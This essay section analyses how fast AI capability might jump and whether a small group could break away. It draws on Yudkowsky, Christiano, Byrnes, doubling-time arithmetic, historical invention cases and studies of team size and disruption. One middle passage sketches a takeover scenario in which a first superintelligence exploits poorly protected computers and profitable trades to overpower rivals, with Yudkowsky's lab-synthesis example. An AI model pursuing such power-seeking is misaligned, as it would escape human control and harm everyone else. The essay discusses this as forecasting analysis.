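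Yudkowsky and Christiano also applied their views to AI self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined minds that ran a million times faster than ours, so that all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing would fit into 21 hours. He asked why such minds should still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Christiano replied that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many months will separate the two systems or whether the same company will own both.

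### Byrnes and the undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends the basement picture, which he believes more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance reject. He thinks large language models are the wrong kind of program and will never be able to do things like start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects someone to find a different, neglected method, closer to the way the brain learns, and to get from there to superintelligence very quickly. By superintelligence he means an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

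He gives unusually definite numbers, though he presents them as guesses:

- **Computing:** about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI from nothing to human level and then run it at human speed.
- **Research:** between 0 and 30 person-years of work would separate the point where the method is clearly relevant to human-level AI from superintelligence.
- **Calendar time:** the same step would take between 0 and 2 years.
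- **Who could do it:** once people knew the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system.

For comparison, he says the equivalent step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He thought his method would probably arrive 5 to 25 years after he wrote.

Byrnes's estimate of the computing needed is a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A desktop machine running a hundred trillion operations a second would take about six years. Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, each capable of roughly a thousand trillion, could do it in a little over three weeks at full speed. Byrnes expected researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks, and thought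 a single gaming card might take many months. So he has in mind a small rented cluster, which is more powerful than most hobbyists' own machines but which a few people with some savings could comfortably afford.

### The argument from the brain

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million copies of a similar unit, each with roughly six layers. The units start out more or less random and learn from experience. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the genome, which isn't very large. Evolution had little time to redesign the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah had needed. He concludes that a fairly simple method of general learning exists and that AI researchers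 haven't found it.

The brain shows that physical matter can learn this well on about 20 watts, but it is weaker evidence that the last stage of research will be short. A method can take few words to describe and still be very hard to find. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued, for example, that a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but that it took many years of research to reach the models of 2025. The commenter also thought the brain looked considerably more complicated than a language model.

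Byrnes would agree that the method is hard to find, but he thinks most of the difficulty comes before anyone takes the method seriously. Language models became useful early because they imitate enormous amounts of human writing. An AI that learned more like a brain would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would be unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work that language models could not, it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to becoming superhuman.

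He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a profitable method by saying that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for years. His examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, and its proof may turn out to be elegant. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made. Also, far fewer people tried to improve suitcases than are trying to improve AI.

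Other critics expect language models to reach superintelligence first, or to discover the new method themselves. Byrnes disagrees, but says he won't argue the point in the essay. He expects the models to help researchers much as search engines and programming tools do. His forecast therefore depends on a belief that he gives little evidence for in the essay, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong.

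Byrnes spends more effort on Christiano's objection, which is that developers could make up for a poor early version of a program by using more hardware, running it faster or making many copies of it. The program would then be useful well before it matched the brain, and progress would be gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think what that bottleneck could be. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

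The reader's comment suggests that efficiency is a bottleneck. The first successful version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain. Somebody with a giant cluster would then get it working more than a year before a gaming card was enough, and could use it to automate much of AI research. Even in chess and Go, programs took many years to go from good amateur play to beating the best humans. The reader also estimated that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, if developers use the best settings at each scale. That increase is modest for a large company but a serious obstacle for someone with one graphics card.

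In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about the common belief that a long series of improvements in method has cut language models' computing needs by several orders of magnitude. A new kind of AI might need a similar series, which would slow it down. Byrnes thinks this account of language models is somewhat misleading, and that whatever truth it has comes from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing. He doesn't expect brain-like AI to share that dependence. That expectation is consistent with the rest of his view, but nobody can check it until someone builds such an AI.

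### Two conditions at once

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes does not need an AI to improve itself. He uses a formula from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to take off suddenly usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that the effort of automated AI researchers will more than make up for it. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be so low after the discovery that a few human researchers will be enough, and that self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

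A small group can break away only if the method is simple and the group has access to good computers. If the method were simple but only five companies owned suitable machines, an outsider might begin the breakthrough, but one of the five would have to carry it out. No small group could finish a method that took a million person-years to perfect, even if everybody had suitable machines. Byrnes's scenario meets both conditions, the second because chip factories and cloud-computing companies have already spread powerful processors around the world.

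His answers to the questions about origin and inputs are therefore quite different. The decisive idea could come from a few people working with imported chips, free software and a century of published neuroscience. In one respect, this group is less fragile than a company that depends on its suppliers, because it needs only chips that already exist. A supplier that stopped selling would be too late to prevent the breakthrough.

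Byrnes has a harder time explaining how the first group would keep its lead. If tens of thousands of groups could reproduce the work, and the last step takes at most 30 person-years, that lead shouldn't last long. He also expects the research to advance through small experiments that people publish openly, so several teams reading the same papers might take the last step within months of one another.

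He has two answers. First, rivals may not know there is anything to copy, because he expects the developers to reach superintelligence while still testing the system, before they release it or perhaps even use it much themselves. Second, the first superintelligence would find many unused opportunities, such as profitable trades and poorly protected computers, and could use each gain to get the next. He thinks this would let it overpower any competitor if it chose to. Both answers depend on the first system growing very quickly before anyone else catches up.

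### Thirteen doublings

We can calculate how quickly the group has to grow. Suppose it starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's productive capacity, counting everything that people and machines can do. To match the world's capacity today, it must double its own about 13.3 times, since 2^13.3 is about 10,000. Suppose also that others need six months to copy whatever gives the group its advantage.

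| The group doubles every | Time to match today's world | Growth in the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 200 years | 2% |
| month | 13 months | 64-fold |
| week | 3 months | no limit short of the whole world |

If the group doubles its capacity every 15 years, Hanson's figure for the world economy over the last century, it never catches up with the world, which is growing just as fast. If it doubles every month, it grows 64-fold in the six months before competitors copy it, but still has less than 1% of the world's capacity. If it doubles every week, it overtakes the world when its competitors are only halfway through copying it.

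In general, a group that starts with a share *s* of the world's capacity needs log₂(1/*s*) doublings. If others take a time *c* to copy it, it overtakes the world first only if its doubling time is shorter than

*c* / log₂(1/*s*).

If copying takes six months, the group in the example can take at most about two weeks per doubling. A firm with 1% of the world's capacity could take up to four weeks, and one with 10% could take eight. A garage with one ten-millionth would need 23 doublings, each in about eight days. The garage is a million times smaller than the firm with 10% but only has to grow about seven times as fast, so being small is less of a handicap than the difference in size suggests.

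The calculation leaves out how the group would double its capacity. The group could use better software to double what its existing computers achieve, and it could rent more machines within hours. But the last three doublings would take it from an eighth of the world's capacity to the whole. No rental market could supply that much, and new chip factories take years to build. At Jane Street, someone in the audience made a similar point about tanks, which nobody can build without mines and factories. Yudkowsky replied that a very clever AI would build its own kind of infrastructure, and that it might start by emailing a protein design to a laboratory that could send back the finished molecule within 72 hours. His example shows how one step could be fast, but not that an AI could repeat such steps until it had replaced the mines, factories and power stations that everyone else uses.

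Fast doubling also won't let a small group break away if others can copy its improvements equally fast. Hanson thought a future economy might double every few weeks, but he expected nearly everyone to take part. If every competitor's capability doubles each month and the rest copy the leader's improvements within two weeks, the leader will never be more than about 1.4 times as capable as a rival that started with the same resources.

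## Case histories of garages, company laboratories and isolated countries

Rivals have taken from a few weeks to several years to copy the best-known inventions since 1900. Historians can usually say where each invention's idea and parts came from. The cases range from two friends with $538 to a government project that employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

### Two garages in California

In 1938 the engineers Bill Hewlett and Dave Packard set up a workshop in a rented garage in Palo Alto. Their first successful product was an audio oscillator, which makes a steady tone for testing sound equipment. The tone dies away if the circuit amplifies its own signal too little and distorts if it amplifies it too much, so Hewlett added a small light bulb to regulate the amplification. A stronger signal heated the bulb's filament, which raised its resistance and reduced the amplification. The first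 model sold for $54.40 when competing instruments cost $200 or more, and Walt Disney's studio bought eight of an improved version for the film *Fantasia*.

Hewlett had designed the oscillator at Stanford University, where he studied under the radio engineer Frederick Terman. Terman urged the two men to start a company, and he got Packard a paid research post at Stanford so that Packard could afford to leave his job at General Electric. The circuit used negative feedback, which Harold Black had invented in 1927 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Another Bell engineer, Larned Meacham, published an oscillator steadied by a lamp in 1938. Hewlett combined these ideas in a simple circuit that was cheap to make.

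The garage was therefore used more for production than for invention. The company's lead is hard to date because the oscillator was a small part of the instrument business. Sales in the first full year were about $5,000, and General Radio, the established maker of such instruments, remained larger for years.

Apple's garage played an even smaller part. Steve Wozniak designed the Apple I while working for Hewlett-Packard, and he and Steve Jobs began selling it in 1976. In a 2014 interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, Wozniak called the garage "a bit of a myth". He said they did no designing, prototyping or manufacturing there, and he did most of the work in his cubicle at Hewlett-Packard. They took finished boards to the garage, checked that they worked and drove them to the shop that had ordered them.

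Wozniak bought the microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's arithmetic and controls its other parts, from MOS Technology in Pennsylvania. Engineers who had left Motorola designed this chip, the 6502, and it sold for $25 when similar chips from Intel and Motorola had been selling for well over $100. A company in New Mexico had been selling hobbyists a computer kit, the Altair 8800, since 1975, before Apple sold its first computer. The Apple II of 1977 was a much better product, but Commodore and Tandy brought out ready-to-use computers in the same year, and Tandy's outsold the Apple II for the rest of the decade.

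Both companies started soon after parts or research that had taken large firms years to produce became cheap to buy or free to read. That made it easier for two people to start a company, but everyone else could get the same parts and papers.

### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright are much better evidence that rapid progress can happen in a garage. They ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and estimated that they had spent less than $1,000 by the time they flew on 17 December 1903. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department, but his machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights' flight.

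The Wright brothers started with other people's work. In 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian for everything it could send him on flight. They took their first figures for lift from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot, and the braced two-wing structure from Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who became their regular correspondent. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and tested as many as 200 small wings in it. They also concluded that a standard figure for air pressure, in use since the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high. They devised their own system of control, which twisted the wings to balance the aircraft.

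The Wright brothers bought ordinary materials, such as spruce and muslin. No car company would supply an engine light enough, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, made one in about six weeks around an aluminium block cast by a local foundry. Aluminium was a precious metal until an industrial process cut its price in the 1880s, so a bicycle shop could hardly have made the same engine thirty years earlier.

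By October 1905 Wilbur Wright could fly 24 miles in 39 minutes. The brothers then stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared that competitors would copy their machine before they had sold it. In Paris, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew about 60 metres in public in October 1906 and 220 metres that November. When Wilbur flew in France in August 1908, French pilots immediately saw that his control was far better than theirs. A year later, at an air meeting in Reims, Henri Farman and Glenn Curtiss won the main prizes for distance and speed in aircraft that the Wrights had not designed.

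The Wright brothers' lead lasted a little under six years from the first flight, or a little under four from the first practical aeroplane. That is long for so small a group. Secrecy helped, and so did widespread disbelief, which kept people from trying to copy them. But the brothers could not use their lead to extend it, because an aeroplane did not help them design the next one. They spent much of the following years suing competitors over their patent. If an invention can improve its own successors, four years might be enough for a small group to get very far ahead, which is why Yudkowsky's argument depends so heavily on that feedback.

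### Bell Labs and the transistor

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, and that about a third of them were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of the US total. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, who worked there in William Shockley's group, made the first transistor in December 1947. It was a piece of germanium that could amplify a signal, so it could replace vacuum tubes, which were fragile and used a lot of power.

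Bell's researchers also needed outside knowledge. Much of the theory of how electrons move through crystals came from Europe, and physicists at Purdue University had learned to make very pure germanium for wartime radar. Others had access to the same knowledge. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, built a device very similar to Bell's transistor without having seen it. If Bell had kept the transistor secret, it would probably have had a competitor within a year.

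AT&T's Bell Laboratories shared the transistor with other companies, which helped to end its own lead after about five years. The US government had sued AT&T in January 1949, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment, and Bell's managers were anxious not to look greedy. In April 1952 they invited over 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on the transistor, which included a visit to the factory. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. One Bell manager, Jack Morton, favoured sharing because Bell would benefit from other people's improvements. By 1954 Texas Instruments, which had hired the Bell chemist Gordon Teal, was selling silicon transistors, which worked at higher temperatures than germanium ones.

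The lawsuit also produced something close to an experiment. AT&T settled it in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The decree required AT&T to stay out of every business other than telecommunications and to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone except three large companies that already had exchange agreements with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all those in force in the country, and only 42% of them mainly concerned telecommunications.

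Watzinger and colleagues measured how much others used Bell's patents by counting the later patents that cited them. Because citations also change as technologies go in and out of fashion, they compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before 1949. They left out Bell patents published after the lawsuit began, in case the lawsuit had changed what Bell chose to patent. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others. The two groups were cited at almost the same rate from 1949 to 1954. The rates diverged in 1955, when companies could already have known that free licensing was coming, and converged again around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

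Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, about 1,000 extra citations, over roughly five years. Citations by young and small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, old companies by only about 6%. Companies that already had a licence showed no measurable increase, as one would expect if free access caused the rise. In technical fields with at least one opened Bell patent, the total number of new patents rose by about 25% compared with similar fields.

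Free patents did almost nothing to help later inventors in telecommunications. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so an outsider who could legally make a better telephone had nobody to sell it to. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the study, again found a lasting increase in invention only outside telecommunications.

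Hanson expected leaks and trade to shorten a leader's advantage, and outside telecommunications Bell's ideas did spread to people who improved on them. But in telecommunications, AT&T stayed ahead even after losing its exclusive right to the ideas, because it controlled the customers. A firm that wants a long lead may do better to own something rivals can't copy than to guard its discoveries.

A 17% increase suggests that about six in seven of the later citations would have happened without the decree. But Bell had already been licensing its patents for between 1% and 6% of the sales price, and the patents described the inventions publicly. The study therefore measures the effect of making published, fairly cheap inventions free to use. The effect of opening up a company's secrets could be much larger. There is a hint of this in the transistor patents, whose citations rose by 52% after Bell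 began to license them on standard terms. Citations did not jump again when royalties fell to zero in 1956, so a clear right to use the idea seems to have mattered more than the price. Watzinger and colleagues warn against relying on the 52% figure, because no ordinary patent is a fair comparison for the transistor.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the usual example of a single organisation that jumped ahead of the world. It cost about $2 billion at the time, or around $23 billion in 2018 dollars (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). More than nine-tenths of the money went on factories and on making uranium and plutonium, so the project was mainly a feat of production. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only a few per cent.

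The Manhattan Project's central ideas came from abroad. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out what had happened. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the rare form of uranium rather than tons. Many of the project's leading scientists were also from abroad. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, came from Italy; Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, came from Germany; and Leo Szilard, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann came from Hungary. About two-thirds of the uranium came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, whose director had shipped over 1,000 tons of ore to New York in 1940 for safekeeping. The United States was the richest country in the world and could probably have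 built a bomb without some of this foreign help, but it would have taken a long time.

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later, in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Historians commonly think that spying saved the Soviet Union one to three years. The United States also revealed a great deal openly. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and within a week the government published a long technical account of how the project had developed it. Britain, whose scientists had taken part, lost access to American work in 1946 and did not test its own bomb until 1952.

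The United States did not use those four years to pull far ahead of all other countries. By most estimates it had only about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty two years later. It probably produced at least a third of the world's output when the war ended. With a third, it would have had to double its output within the four years to match all other countries combined, even if theirs had not grown. Bombs do not help build factories, and the country might have had to threaten or fight a war to turn its lead into a broader advantage. The project is strong evidence that one organisation can move far ahead in a particular capability, but weak evidence that such a lead reinforces itself.

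### Soviet computing

The Soviet Union was a large country with good scientists but limited contact with the leaders in computing. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv ran its first program on a computer called MESM in late 1950. The team had read some Western work but had no access to a Western computer, and built MESM from Soviet parts. Researchers in Manchester and Cambridge had run stored programs in 1948 and 1949, so the Soviet team was about two years behind. Lebedev's next machine, BESM, was among the fastest in Europe a few years later. Soviet engineers also tried designs that almost nobody else did, such as Setun, a 1958 computer that used base three instead of base two.

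In 1964 IBM, the largest American computer company, announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet factories were then making many different computers that could not share programs, and customers had to write most of their programs themselves. Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family too. It chose to copy IBM's design instead of extending a Soviet one, which would let it use the huge collection of programs written for IBM machines. East Germany and other allies joined the project. Lebedev opposed the decision, and some Soviet engineers preferred a partnership with a British company. The first machines of the new family appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 computers and two years after it announced their successor.

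The delay had grown from about two years to about seven. Isolation was one cause, since Western governments restricted the export of advanced computers and the Soviet authorities hid many designs from one another's engineers. But historians also give other reasons. Slava Gerovitch and Benjamin Peters, who have studied the failure of Soviet plans for a national computer network, put much of the blame on ministries that protected their authority and would not cooperate. Planners judged a computer factory mainly on how many machines it delivered, so it had little reason to supply software, spare parts or repairs. Plant managers often had little interest in computers that would reveal their true stocks and output to Moscow. Soviet industry was also bad at making reliable components and disk drives in quantity, even when its designers were excellent.

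The effects of isolation and planning are hard to separate because the same country had both. Japanese companies also started behind and copied IBM, but they could license IBM's patents from 1960 and buy American machines and parts. By the mid-1970s, Fujitsu and Hitachi were selling large computers that could compete with IBM's. However, Japan also had private firms that competed for customers, so comparing the two countries does not isolate the effect of trade either.

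Under the research production function, a completely isolated region with a quarter of the world's researchers stays about 35 years behind if research staff grows by 4% a year, but only about ten years behind if it grows by 15%, which may be more realistic for a young field like computing. A seven-year lag is compatible with near-complete isolation in a fast-growing field and with partial isolation in a slower one, so the function can't settle the matter. The decision to copy is better evidence, because a government with thousands of capable engineers concluded that it would gain more from a foreign design, and the programs others had written for it, than from continuing alone.

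### A survey of sudden jumps

Either side can pick single cases that suit it, so it helps to look at a longer list. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, searched the history of technology for jumps to learn whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

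AI Impacts (2019) deliberately looked for trends that contained sudden jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions, many of them through questions on Facebook and Quora and a cash reward, and some through an image search for graphs with a sudden rise. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them, and it left about fifty unfinished or unexamined. Because the search favored trends with jumps, the share of its trends that contain one is something like an upper limit for technology in general.

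To measure a jump, the researchers asked how long the old trend would have taken to make the same progress, and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / (old rate per year) − years since the last value

Their example is a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than 100 as large. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to mean much.

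AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps, caused by 63 events. Only ten of these events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained such a jump. AI Impacts does not sort the ten events by the size of the group responsible, but their histories allow a rough sorting.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | Egyptian state |
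| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 | shipping company |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | company with naval ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | arms maker and German military |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 | two airmen in a modified bomber |
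| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 | public authority |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | US government |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 | Soviet government |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 | two small university groups |

By this count, small groups made one of the ten jumps, or two if the airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown qualify. They flew as a pair, but Vickers had built their aircraft for the war and Rolls-Royce had made the engines. The superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, is a clearer example of a small group's work. Small teams in Houston and in Huntsville, Alabama, found it by mixing and baking oxides, a year after IBM researchers in Zurich had discovered the first superconductor of this type. A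 group in Beijing announced the same result within weeks. The share is uncertain because the ten events are few and far from a random sample, so they support only the conclusion that well-funded organisations made most of the jumps.

A jump in a trend also doesn't necessarily produce a lead that gives anyone power. The *Great Eastern* remained the biggest ship on many measures for about forty years because few people wanted a bigger one, and it lost money. The first Atlantic cable failed after about a month. The Soviet Union's long-range missile changed the balance of power, but the United States flew one over a similar range about fifteen months later.

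Grace, who led the work, noticed that jumps were most common in measurements that nobody was mainly trying to improve. Sixteen trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. In a typical case, the Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with about one mile for the previous record that she knew of, because the Germans wanted to frighten Paris from a distance and were willing to give up accuracy and explosive power. This fits Christiano's argument that when many people pursue a goal, few big improvements are left to find. Nuclear weapons, which depended on a newly discovered source of energy, are the major exception. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and the image-recognition contest that the program AlexNet won in 2012, had no substantial jump.

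She also observed that 15 of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. This supports the other side, because a jump may then be a warning of faster progress to come, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

The Wright brothers don't appear among the survey's jumps. Their first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so even if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft speeds then rose quickly for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, until aircraft had enough range and Alcock and Brown crossed about four times as fast as the ships. The survey credits the sudden jump to the last people in a long line of improvers, so its method can miss a garage inventor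 who starts a technological revolution.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, used a less selective list of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology and judged each one mostly from its encyclopedia entry. It counted 12 big jumps (24%), including the Wright brothers'. The test was looser than the one AI Impacts used. Of eight technologies that both projects examined, the author thought seven had plausibly made a big jump, while AI Impacts had found a jump in only three.

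One commenter there thought the exercise asked the wrong question, since almost anything looks gradual to someone who searches the archives for long enough. The commenter proposed asking whether other groups had time to react, and gave the example of how large ships would have looked to the Aztecs or the rulers of Japan. This is a good objection, because slow progress inside one connected region can still overwhelm people outside it. European shipbuilding improved over centuries, but the Aztecs had about two years between the first Spanish arrival in force on their coast and the fall of their capital.

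### What the cases leave out

People remember the garages in Palo Alto and Los Altos because the companies that started there became enormous. Histories rarely record the garage companies that went bankrupt, so we can count the successes but not the attempts. The number of attempts can change what we conclude from the successes.

Suppose that, over a decade, 10,000 pairs of engineers working in garages produce three famous inventions in total, while 50 company laboratories with 2,000 staff each produce five in total. A laboratory is then over 300 times as likely to succeed as a garage. But the garages needed about 6,700 people for each famous invention and the laboratories needed 20,000, so the garages did three times as well per person. Predicting where the next breakthrough will happen requires knowing how many garages and laboratories there are as well as how often each kind succeeds,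 and biographies of founders don't provide either figure.

Successful secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction, because a lead that nobody hears about can't become a famous case. Between 1970 and 1973, James Ellis and Clifford Cocks at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ worked out how two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency did not reveal this until 1997, but university researchers in the United States independently published the general idea in 1976 and a version of Cocks's scheme in 1977. Even near-perfect secrecy therefore kept the lead for only about four years. There may be longer secret leads that historians haven't found. Patent records avoid the bias towards fame because they include thousands of inventors whom nobody has written about, but they omit anything that inventors chose to hide.

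## Statistics on inventors, teams and population size

Sampling companies at random avoids the bias towards famous founders. Audia and Rider (2005), in *A Garage and an Idea*, randomly sampled 90 American start-ups that had received venture capital in the second half of 2004, and managed to interview 32 of them. Eight (25%) had started in a garage, a basement, a student's room or a founder's home, and all eight moved out once they found a suitable office. Audia and Rider also asked 204 business students what share of entrepreneurs start this way, and the average guess was 48%.

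The 25% is a rough estimate. With 32 companies, the true share could easily be anything from one in eight to two in five, and a list of venture-funded companies leaves out those that failed before anyone invested. The small sample matters less for the figures on experience because they are so lopsided. Of the 32 companies, 29 were in a business related to the founders' earlier experience, and 16 had founders who had worked together before. Audia and Rider also cite a survey of 100 founders of fast-growing American companies, 71 of whom had copied or adapted an idea from a previous job. Wozniak, who had a job at Hewlett-Packard, was typical in this respect. Much of the knowledge in a garage company comes from larger organisations, as Hanson would expect.

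*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) examined over half a million American patents, measuring each one's success by the number of later patents that cited it. Lone inventors were more likely than teams to produce the least successful patents and less likely to produce the most successful, especially if they belonged to no organisation. This contradicts the idea that working alone leads to both more failures and more breakthroughs because nobody is there to talk the inventor out of a strange idea. Part of the teams' advantage came from their members' varied experience, which mainly prevented failures, and part came from the members' contacts outside the team, which mainly helped to produce breakthroughs.

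Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, disputed that teams are always better. They found that lone inventors who have collaborated with others in the past can outperform teams on inventions that are hard to divide into parts for different people to work on separately.

### Teams and the disruption index

*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million research papers and 2.1 million American patents. The average number of authors on a science paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.7 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2000. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

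Team papers in science received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Since team papers had at least three or four authors on average by 2000, solo authors still received more citations per person. In the 1950s a solo author was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers in science, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive 1,000 citations, which is probably more than the extra people can account for. Excluding authors' citations of their own work made little difference.

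Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a paper can get plenty by adding detail to something already popular. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), therefore tried to measure whether a piece of work replaces what came before it or builds on it. They used more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and a measure called the disruption index:

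D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- **F** is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list.
- **B** is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- **R** is the number that cite at least one of those works but ignore the paper.

Suppose a paper on batteries lists two older papers as references. Ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it together with an older one, and three cite only the older ones. The index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, so the new paper has mildly disrupted its field. The score would be 1 if all ten later papers cited only the new paper, and −1 if all ten cited it together with an older one.

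Wu and colleagues found that the score fell as teams grew. Small teams more often drew on older and less popular ideas, and their work took longer to be recognized. Large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas. Most of the difference remained when the researchers compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so it wasn't just due to unusual people preferring small teams.

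Lin, Li and Wu (2025) concluded in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the disruption index mainly shows whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. A paper that displaces something unimportant can therefore score well.

The index is also very sensitive to missing data. If the database has lost the battery paper's reference list, B and R are both zero and all seven papers that cite it count towards F, so its score jumps from 0.3 to 7/7, or 1. This matters because Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the index in 2023 to argue that science and technology had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found that a bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers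 with a score of exactly 1. In a similar database, 97% of such papers had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. As record-keeping improved, these false scores became relatively rarer, so average disruption seemed to fall.

The two groups debated the decline in *Nature* in August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the critics' university, reported that almost the whole decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, Park's business school, reported that his team had found a large decline even with the critics' own data and statistical model. In the title of the comment to which Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied, the critics claimed only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than they had made before.

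Whether small teams are more disruptive than large ones is a separate question from whether science as a whole has become less disruptive, but the same weakness affects both. Solo papers tend to have short reference lists, which raise their disruption scores. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Small teams then scored lower than large ones. Huang and Xie also devised a version of the index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results, and larger teams scored higher on that too.

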